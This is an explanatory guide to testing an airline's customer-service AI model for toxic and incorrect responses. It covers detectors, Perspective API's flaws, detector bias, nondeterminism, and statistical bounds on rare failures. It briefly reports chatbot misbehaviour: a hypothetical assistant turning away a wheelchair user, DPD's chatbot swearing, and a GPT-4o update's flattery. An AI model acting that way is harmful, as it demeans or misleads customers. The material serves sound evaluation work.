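Suppose a passenger shouted a slur at an airline's customer, and the customer asks the airline's assistant what the word means. An answer that repeats the slur to explain it is not an attack on anyone. A toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges, exempts direct quotes used for analysis and genuine questions about sensitive topics. The airline also has to consider how a screenshot of the answer would look without the customer's question. It could let the assistant explain that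 the word is a slur against a certain group without spelling out the word.

A customer who uses a wheelchair asks an airline's chatbot about boarding and gets the reply, "You may find it more comfortable to travel with another airline." The response is polite, but it turns someone away because of a disability. *SMARTER* (2025) reproduces a research definition of "implicit hate" as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as disability, and this response comes close to meeting it. It is also a greater legal risk than swearing, since it may amount to unlawful discrimination. A policy that mentions only rude or insulting language would miss it, so the airline's policy should explicitly include exclusion.

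The sentence "Police arrested Martin Keller for selling forged tickets" is neutral in tone and would be unobjectionable if true. Widening the definition of toxicity to cover it would not help, because a detector that uses only the text cannot check whether police arrested him. The correctness checks should cover this response.

Finally, the assistant jokes to a customer, "Eleven hours in the air! Your fanny will need a rest." In the United States "fanny" is a mild word for the buttocks, while in Britain it is a vulgar word for the female genitals. Other languages have similar differences. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of the Mandarin word *xífù*, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere, so a joke about someone's *xífù* can refer to a different person depending on the country. The airline can apply the standards of the customer's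 country or, with little loss, have the assistant avoid jokes altogether.

### How detectors work

The simplest detector is a word list. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) analysed 110 million messages from the social network Parler and counted a message as hate speech if it contained at least one term from a dictionary of slurs. A list is fast and predictable, and anyone can see why it flagged a response. But it would block the explanation of the slur and miss the remark about the wheelchair. An airline's assistant has almost no reason to use certain words, though, so a short list of them causes few false alarms. Such a list would probably have caught the swearing by DPD's chatbot.

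A classifier learns from examples instead. The Parler researchers also used Detoxify, a free classifier built on a small language model with about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers trained it on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the company blocks responses that score above a threshold it chooses. The score estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how bad it is, so a mild insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, so it might well block the response with the good news about the suitcase.

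A guard model is a language model trained to judge conversations against a list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, starts its verdict with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token can serve as a score. Because a guard model can read the customer's message along with the response, it is more likely to recognise that the assistant was explaining a slur. Its list usually also covers many subjects other than toxicity, such as fraud, privacy and weapons. An airline that wants to count abusive responses should therefore record the category in the guard model's output as well as the verdict.

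The newest kind of detector reads a policy the company has written. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the airline could add a rule such as "Flag any response that discourages a customer from flying because of a disability" without training anything. The results depend on how complicated the policy is. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations with matching policies and asked which rules each conversation broke.

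| Share of conversations with exactly the right set of broken rules | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading the whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, reading the whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

The scoring is strict. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a model that found five of them got no credit, although finding one is enough to block a response. Still, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a good reason to write rules without exceptions, or to have the model judge them one by one, though the second option requires sixteen judgments per response for a policy with sixteen rules.

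Zhang and colleagues also found that models reacted to a keyword without accounting for who was speaking. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view even when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. A detector that made the same mistake would block "It is not true that disabled passengers have to travel with a companion."

### The rise and closure of Perspective API

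For most of the past decade, researchers measured toxicity with the same classifier, Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help newspapers and forums moderate readers' comments. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) A website could send in a comment and receive a toxicity score within about a tenth of a second, for free. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day.

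Developers of language models then adopted Perspective to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from their training data. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used it in both ways, according to Tech Brew's interview with the Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman (*How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*). The standard test was RealToxicityPrompts, created by researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. Testers give a model the beginning of a sentence, chosen to provoke something offensive, and let it write the rest. They then use Perspective to score how readily the model produces toxic text, so the outcome depends on Perspective as much as on the model.

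Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and concluded that it had never been fit for this central role. One problem was that its training labels didn't match its published definition. Under the definition, a toxic comment had to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if either was true. "That's a stupid rule, but thanks for explaining" is a little rude and would drive nobody away, so it could be labelled toxic in training without meeting the definition. It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

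The scores were also hard to interpret. Jigsaw calibrated them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If nine out of ten texts with a score of 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic, then a toxic text is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. The airline's assistant gives about 100,000 harmless responses for each toxic one, so a response with the same score would have only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being toxic. Many researchers nevertheless treated every text above a fixed threshold, such as 0.7, as toxic, often without reporting the threshold. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention, so a long response that ended with an insult could get a low score.

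Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving users version numbers to refer to. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring the outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, also changed the models' ranking for toxicity. A company that compared this year's score with last year's could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's retraining for an improvement in its language model.

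Some developers used the Perspective classifier both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly rated a dialect as toxic, the filter removed that dialect from the training data, and the model then scored better for not using it. Nobody could have noticed the error from the scores alone.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that much of this criticism is possible because Jigsaw published more about Perspective than its competitors did about their tools. Detectors that outsiders know less about may be no better. In real-world tests, Perspective recognised hate speech poorly but still did better than academic models.

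Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new detectors with the old one, but they cannot use the archive to score new text. A company that uses a Perspective score as the pass mark in its release test will need a new pass mark as well as a new detector, because 0.7 on one scale does not correspond to 0.7 on another. It can find the new mark by running both detectors on the same responses while Perspective still works.

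### Bias against identities and dialects

In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. People who write abusive comments often name the group they are attacking, so a classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had responded by adding harmless sentences with words such as "gay" and "Muslim" to the training data.

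Other moderation services share this bias with Perspective. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services with five million queries and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged both replies that argued against hate and slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and they missed hate in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

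Toxicity scores also vary with dialect and language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* summarises research showing that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders cannot explain these gaps because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or how.

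The airline's false alarms may therefore fall mostly on certain customers. If the detector reacts to the word "gay", a man who asks whether he and his husband can use a family discount is more likely to get a refusal, which is bad service and possibly discrimination. The airline can test for this with pairs of harmless responses that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Yes, we serve halal meals for Muslim passengers" and "Yes, we serve kosher meals for Jewish passengers". If the detector flags one kind of response much more often than the other, the average false-alarm rate understates the problem for that group.

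### Specialised fields

Some harmful requests look innocent to anyone without specialist knowledge. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to obscure large haircuts may be planning to mislead investors. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, ExpGuard, on about 57,000 examples, about 20,000 of them from finance, medicine and law, and tested it on 2,275 more from those fields.

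They reported the results mainly as F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of harmful items that a detector catches) and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). F1 is low if either is low. On responses, Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service each had an F1 of 0.6%. This is weak evidence about their ability to find abuse, because fraudulent schemes and bad medical advice are seldom rude. But it shows that a bank relying on a toxicity detector to catch such content would have practically no protection.

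ExpGuard scored 92.7% on responses, compared with 77.4% for WildGuard, an established open guard model. Most of that lead comes from ExpGuard flagging responses more readily, which usually catches more harmful ones. ExpGuard also wrongly flagged 6.8% of the harmless responses, compared with 1.1% for WildGuard.

A fairer comparison is recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that only 1% of harmless responses score above it, then measures the share of harmful responses that score above it. Both models caught 64.2% of the harmful responses by this measure. On users' messages, ExpGuard caught 86.2% of the harmful ones and the other model caught 67.0%. ExpGuard's specialised training therefore helps more with screening messages than with screening responses, at least if the company can tolerate few false alarms. For the airline, even a 1% rate would mean blocking about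 10,000 harmless responses each month.

Three language models chose the labels for the test by majority vote. Experts checked only the finance labels and agreed with nearly all of them. Some labels in the wider collection are debatable. For example, one prompt asks how to perform Durkan's test, in which a doctor presses on the wrist to diagnose a trapped nerve. Two of the models classified it as a request for unqualified professional advice, and the third classified it as harmless. A company that runs a service for nurses would also consider it harmless.

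### Local language

Chu and colleagues, who work at a Taiwanese telecommunications company, addressed a similar problem with local usage. They trained Llama Guard 3 further on about 16,000 prompts, mostly from Taiwanese chatbot users and a popular Taiwanese forum. They then tested the resulting model, TWGuard, on 665 other prompts, a fifth of them harmful.

| | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
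|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 56.4% | 2.6% |
| TWGuard | 94.0% | 0.2% |

About 69% of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed were rhetorical questions in a style typical of Taiwanese internet slang. One was phrased as a request for information about how many years it would take for homosexuals to die out now that they could marry.

Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made the opposite mistake. In strict mode, it flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. A detector can support a user's language but apply another country's standards. One of the flagged prompts, for example, was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which is ordinary in Taiwan but sensitive in some other places where people speak Mandarin.

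TWGuard had an advantage in this comparison because its test prompts came from the same collection as its training data. The study covers only what users write, so TWGuard might do less well on an assistant's responses. A version trained on only 1,078 examples still caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, which is encouraging for smaller companies. An airline could label that many examples in a few days.

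### Detectors in use now

Companies can choose among dozens of detectors, some commercial and some free to download. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 of them, including general language models asked to judge whether a text was harmful. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells detectors. Its responses contain no hate speech, so the table also gives results for hate speech in users' messages, which is closer to toxicity.

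| Detector | Hate speech caught (users' messages) | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (general model) | 91% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 85% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| Lakera Guard | 83% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 76% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 71% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 |
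| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 64% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 |

GPT-5.2 caught nearly all the harmful responses but missed more than a third of the hate speech, so an airline worried about abuse should not choose a detector by its overall score. (GPT-5.2 is no longer one of OpenAI's strongest models, and newer ones may do better.) Qwen3Guard has the best combination of speed and accuracy in the table. Its result depends on the strict mode, which treats responses labelled "controversial" as harmful. If the airline lets those through, Qwen3Guard catches 88.8% of harmful responses instead of 95.8%. Lakera Guard's false alarms would block about 140,000 of the airline's good responses a month.

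A newer detector can perform worse than an older one. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Llama Guard 4 averaged an F1 of 68.9% on six collections of responses, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 70.5%. WildGuard, which also predates Llama Guard 4, reached 81.4%.

A detector with zero false alarms in the table could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.3%, because Waibl and colleagues tested it on only 300 harmless responses. At that rate, it would flag 13,000 of the airline's good responses a month to catch at most ten toxic ones. The airline can get a much better estimate by running the detector on 100,000 of its own past responses. The airline would expect only one of them to be toxic, so almost everything the detector flags will be a false alarm.

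Estimating the miss rate is harder, because ten toxic responses a month are too few to test with and the public collections leave out the difficult cases. Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded borderline hate speech from their users' messages, so their figures are little help in predicting how a detector would handle the remark to the customer in the wheelchair. The airline will have to write such examples itself or have a language model write them. If a model writes them, a detector built on a related model may score misleadingly well, as Waibl and colleagues discovered by accident. In their first run, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful texts, well ahead of every competitor, but another Mistral model had written some of those texts. After they had a different model rephrase the Mistral-written texts, the score fell to 94%, while the other detectors'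 scores barely changed.

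## Why varying output is hard to test

Even a perfect checker would judge only the response it was given. The airline also needs to know how often its assistant gives a bad response, which is hard to measure because the assistant may answer the same question differently an hour later.

Ordinary software is easier to test. Suppose the airline also has a fare calculator that adds taxes and baggage fees to the ticket price. If a tester enters a $400 ticket with one suitcase and the calculator correctly returns $462, every later customer who enters the same things will also get $462, until someone changes the program or its price tables. Until then, the tester needs to check that input only once.

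One correct answer from the assistant shows only that it can answer correctly. If 5% of its answers to the refund question are "48 hours", a single test passes 95% of the time. Suppose the engineers treat a failure as a fluke, ask again and accept the second answer. The error then stops a release only if it comes up twice in a row, which happens once in 400 attempts. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe the same difficulty with AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. A test may pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed the system. They write that correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". The airline's test of the refund question should therefore produce a percentage.

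### Random sampling and temperature

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. Developers control the draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the refund answer, "24" had a probability of 0.93 and "48" had 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both and rescales them, which lowers the probability of "48" to about 0.003. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so "48" should never appear.

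Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each and counted the distinct answers.

| Distinct answers as a share of runs | gpt-4o-mini | llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, identical prompt | 24% | 9% |
| Temperature 0, slightly reworded prompts | 57% | 27% |
| Temperature 0.7, identical prompt | 99% | 99% |

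The lowest possible value is 3% to 5%, because the first answer always counts as distinct. The count also treats "24 hours" and "one day" as different answers, so it overstates the variation that matters to a customer. Still, gpt-4o-mini clearly gave several different answers at a temperature of zero.

A low temperature also does not make the answers correct. If the model assigns a higher probability to "48" than to the correct "24" when customers phrase the question in a certain way, all of those customers will get the wrong answer at a temperature of zero. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sent safety-related prompts to a small Google model and counted every unsafe or incoherent response as a failure. The model failed in 5.5% of runs at a temperature of zero and 7.6% at 1.0. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed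 less often at the higher temperature, in about 8% of runs at zero and 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at zero were incoherent text, possibly because a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while computing 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

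A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive at that moment, and the chip adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though the software never mixes one customer's text with another's. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason commercial services give varying answers at a temperature of zero.

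The rounding errors are usually too small to matter. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times, batched with changing sets of other prompts, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities barely changed, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation grew with batch size and was similar on four types of chip.

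The variation in probability was largest where several tokens had a realistic chance of being chosen. If there are only two candidates, the probability p of the first depends on the difference between their scores. A small change d in that difference changes p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, the probability moves by 2.5 percentage points when p is 0.5, but by only 0.1 points when p is 0.99. At a temperature of zero, rounding can change the choice only if the two leading tokens are almost tied. But a long answer has many places where a near tie can occur, and once one token differs, the model computes the rest of the answer from different text.

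Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. After that, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but a near tie between "24" and "48" could make some answers wrong.

After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, however, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 texts from 26 to 42 seconds, or about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models. A company that rents its model from a provider can't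 rewrite these calculations itself.

Repeatable answers would help the airline investigate complaints, because an engineer could recreate exactly what the customer saw. Testing would still be harder than it is for the fare calculator, because an answer repeats only if the whole input is identical, which rarely happens.

### Hidden dates and model updates

Part of the input is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company or its provider places before the conversation and that the customer never sees. It often includes the current date. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, gave nine models the same questions with every date in 2024. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, none of which depended on the date, differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. The gap reached 14 points in mathematics and 7 in programming.

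These figures are larger than the typical change from one day to the next, because the best and worst of 366 days will be far apart even if most days are similar. The average gap was 2.5 points for multiple choice and 7.8 for mathematics. No date was good for models in general, so a company can't solve the problem by choosing a particular date.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much the date and other factors changed one small model's accuracy, dividing the standard deviation of the accuracy by its average. The date and the wording of the system prompt each produced a variation of 0.78%, batch size 0.61%, and the type of chip 0.48%. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over one week at a temperature of zero, and its accuracy on one set of science questions varied by up to 4 points. Each day they ran every test twice and got identical scores both times, which suggests that the date,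 rather than rounding, caused the variation.

Developers can often remove the date or fix it for a test. But the airline's assistant needs the real date when it talks to customers, to work out whether a flight is at least seven days away. The airline could instead run its release test with several dates.

Model updates can change any answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that a low temperature or a fixed seed (the number that determines the software's random draws) gives repeatable answers only with exactly the same model. Earlier tests of GPT-4o, for example, could not have predicted the flattery that came with the April 2025 update. A test result is evidence only about the version tested, so the airline has to test again after an update.

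### Differently worded questions

Customers also phrase the same question in many different ways. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the questions in well-known benchmarks without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or irrelevant personal details. Reviewers confirmed that 99.8% of the changed questions they examined still contained all the crucial information. For each type of change, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two commercial models lost under the most damaging version, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

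| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Symbols or blank lines around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The largest drop, about 21 points, came when a small open model received questions surrounded by extra symbols. For some models, changes in form accounted for up to half of the variation in whether an answer was right, and differences in question difficulty accounted for the rest. The share due to form is an upper limit because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so it also includes any random differences between runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may be less sensitive to these changes.

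Staff who write test questions tend to spell correctly and use the airline's own vocabulary, but customers typing on their phones at the departure gate often don't. A release test with only tidy questions will probably underestimate the failure rate, so the airline should use real customer messages with the errors left in. Asking a language model to paraphrase the tidy questions is a poor substitute, because the model may make them easier to understand.

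*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides these sources of variation into two kinds. The effects of particular questions, wordings and repetitions average out as a test includes more of each, but collecting more responses does not average out the effects of the temperature, the model or the scoring method. The airline can collect 10,000 responses at a temperature of zero and still not know how the assistant behaves at 0.7.

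### What a clean test proves

Suppose the airline collects 3,000 responses to randomly chosen customer questions and finds nothing toxic. If the true rate of toxic responses is p and the responses are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time. For a test of n responses, that rate solves the equation

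(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the solution is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean responses, the airline can be 95% confident that the rate of toxic responses is below 0.1%. The airline gives 1,000,000 responses a month, so up to 1,000 of them could still be toxic.

To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the airline needs about 300,000 clean responses. At a minute each, reading them would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years. The assistant would probably fail this test, because its true rate is 1 in 100,000 and 300,000 responses would contain three toxic ones on average. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

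If the test does find failures, the airline can use the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound after the two statisticians who introduced it. For x failures in n responses, the upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, adding up over k from 0 to x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n.

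| Toxic responses among 3,000 | Upper bound on the rate | Toxic responses a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,580 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 3,500 |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which splits the 5% evenly between true rates above and below the interval. A test with no failures then gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n. The one-sided version is enough for a company that only worries about the rate being too high.

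A small test can also miss a large increase in toxic responses. If an update made them 50 times as common, there would be 500 a month instead of ten, but a test of 3,000 responses would still have a 22% chance of finding none. Published safety tests have the same limitation. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 930.

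Incorrect responses are easier to measure because they are more common. The airline's release test has 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 98.5%, so it allows up to 15 incorrect answers. A version with the usual failure rate of 1% passes about 95% of the time. A version with a 2% failure rate still passes about 15% of the time, even though it would give customers 10,000 more incorrect responses a month.

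### From a rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the volume multiplied by the failure rate, which gives the airline its ten toxic responses a month. The actual number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about three (√10). A month with five toxic responses followed by one with fourteen is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a fault makes the assistant insult everyone for an hour, the average may still be ten insults a month, but most months will have none and one will have hundreds. A hundred insults in an hour are also much more likely to be reported in the news than a hundred spread over a year.

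The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater compared Google's Gemma 3N E4B with gpt-oss-20b on the same 90 prompts. If only harmful responses count, Gemma would produce about 5,400 failures per 100,000 responses to such prompts and gpt-oss-20b about 1,300. If answering a prompt the model should have refused also counts, the numbers rise to about 19,500 and 1,700. If incoherent text counts too, Gemma stays at about 19,500 and gpt-oss-20b rises to about 7,800. Gemma fails more often under all three definitions, but the ratio ranges from 2.5 to 11.

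### More questions or more repetitions

The airline could collect 3,000 responses by asking 3,000 questions once each or one question 3,000 times. The rule of three gives the same bound in both cases, but in the second case the bound applies only to that question.

Wang divides the variance of test results into two parts. The variance between questions arises because some are harder than others, and the variance within questions arises because the model answers the same one differently each time. Suppose a test has m questions and asks each of them k times. If B is the variance between questions and W the average variance within them, the variance of the measured failure rate is

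B/m + W/(mk)

More repetitions reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

For example, suppose the assistant answers 98% of customers' questions correctly every time and gets the other 2% wrong half the time. Its overall failure rate is 1%. The variance between questions, B, is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01², or 0.0049, and the average variance within a question, W, is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005. The airline's budget covers 1,000 responses.

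| Test design | Standard error of the failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, once each | 0.3 points | 0.004% |
| 100 questions, 10 times each | 0.7 points | 13% |
| 10 questions, 100 times each | 2.2 points | 82% |
| 1 question, 1,000 times | 7.0 points | 98% |

If the airline picks ten questions, all ten will probably be easy, and it will get 1,000 perfect answers. If it then applied the rule of three, it would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%, when it is 1%. Rewording a question helps a little more than repeating it exactly, but it doesn't replace asking questions on other subjects.

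Repetition is still useful when a particular question matters a great deal. The airline gets 50,000 refund questions a month, so it should measure the failure rate for that question precisely and ask the question in many wordings.

The other is a comparison between two versions of a system. If both answer the same questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and most of the remaining noise often comes from random variation in the answers to each question. Wang illustrates this with a benchmark of 164 programming problems, assuming that a model solves half of them. An analysis that ignores that both models solved the same problems can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs of each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. But the airline can't learn from such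 a comparison how either version will do on questions outside the test.

### Several correct answers in a row

If an assistant answers a question correctly 95% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of eight correct answers in a row is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The same calculation applies to a customer who asks eight different questions of this difficulty, or to a rebooking that takes eight steps. With 14 steps, the chance that every step is correct falls below half.

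Whether the errors are independent makes a large difference. Suppose the 5% of wrong answers all go to customers who use one unusual wording. A tester who picks a wording at random and repeats it eight times then gets eight correct answers 95% of the time and eight wrong ones otherwise. If only some of the eight answers are wrong, the error is at least partly random.

Repeated-inference testing runs each prompt many times to find errors that occur only occasionally. A prompt that fails in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. Broadwater tested four models on the same 90 prompts at a temperature of zero, first with three runs per prompt and then with 100. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts with 100 runs. This is largely unavoidable, because extra runs can add failures to a prompt but never remove them. More informatively,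 models with similar scores after three runs could have quite different failure rates after 100.

Broadwater also found that the estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That may be enough for models that fail several percent of the time, but it is far too few for rarer faults, because even 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer responses

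Collecting 300,000 responses for every release would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. One is importance sampling, which means oversampling questions the model tends to get wrong and then correcting the results for the oversampling.

Suppose 2% of the airline's refund questions come from customers who fly within seven days. The assistant gets 1 in 100 of these wrong and almost none of the others, so the overall failure rate is about 1 in 5,000. A random sample of 2,000 questions would probably contain no failures. If the airline instead takes half of its 2,000 questions from customers who fly within seven days, it can expect ten failures. These customers are 25 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure is given a weight of 1/25, or 0.04. With ten failures, the estimated overall rate is 10 × 0.04 / 2,000, or 1 in 5,000, which matches the actual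 rate.

The airline does not know beforehand which questions are risky. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for risky questions. They turned the names and numbers in school mathematics problems into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The program tries random versions, records which values occur in the failures, makes those values more likely in the next round, and repeats this ten times. It keeps including some purely random versions so that it doesn't miss failures with other values.

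This method works because failures cluster. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the errors by a version of gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For one problem and model, the method needed 156 times fewer test questions than random sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. On the other problems, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and in several cases there was hardly any. The method could also distinguish between models that seemed equally good. On one problem, three models all answered correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%.

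Kim and colleagues measured how often a majority vote among several answers was wrong. Voting removes most of the random errors and leaves the ones that cluster. The 156-fold saving came with votes among 16 answers, but with four, the same model and problem showed almost no saving. The airline sends customers a single answer, so it should expect a smaller benefit. Its refund question still suits the method in one way, because a program can vary the fare, booking time and departure date and work out the correct answer from the fare rules.

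The other shortcut makes the failure more common, measures it there and calculates back. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, applies when developers have trained a model further to suppress some failure. It compares the original model with the retrained one and exaggerates the difference in the opposite direction. For each possible next token, it calculates

log p(α) = log p(original) + α × [log p(original) − log p(retrained)] − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

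Setting α = −1 gives the retrained model, and α = 0 gives the original. Positive values move the model further from the retrained version, so the failure becomes more frequent.

In the main example, the model has to compare two password-like secrets without revealing anything through the time the comparison takes, and it fails if it uses an ordinary comparison. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or about 12%. The token probabilities of these failures also show how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases. If each decrease of 1 divides the rate by five, the retrained model, which is 5.5 steps lower, has an estimated failure rate of 12% divided by 5⁵·⁵, or about 1 in 58,000.

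The method assumes that the rate falls by the same factor at every step, so small errors in that factor compound. If each step divided the rate by six instead of five, the estimate would be 1 in 157,000. The method was tested on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues found by direct counting. One of the other four estimates was about eight times too low. An airline that used such an estimate to predict ten toxic responses a month should therefore be prepared for 30, and occasionally for more.

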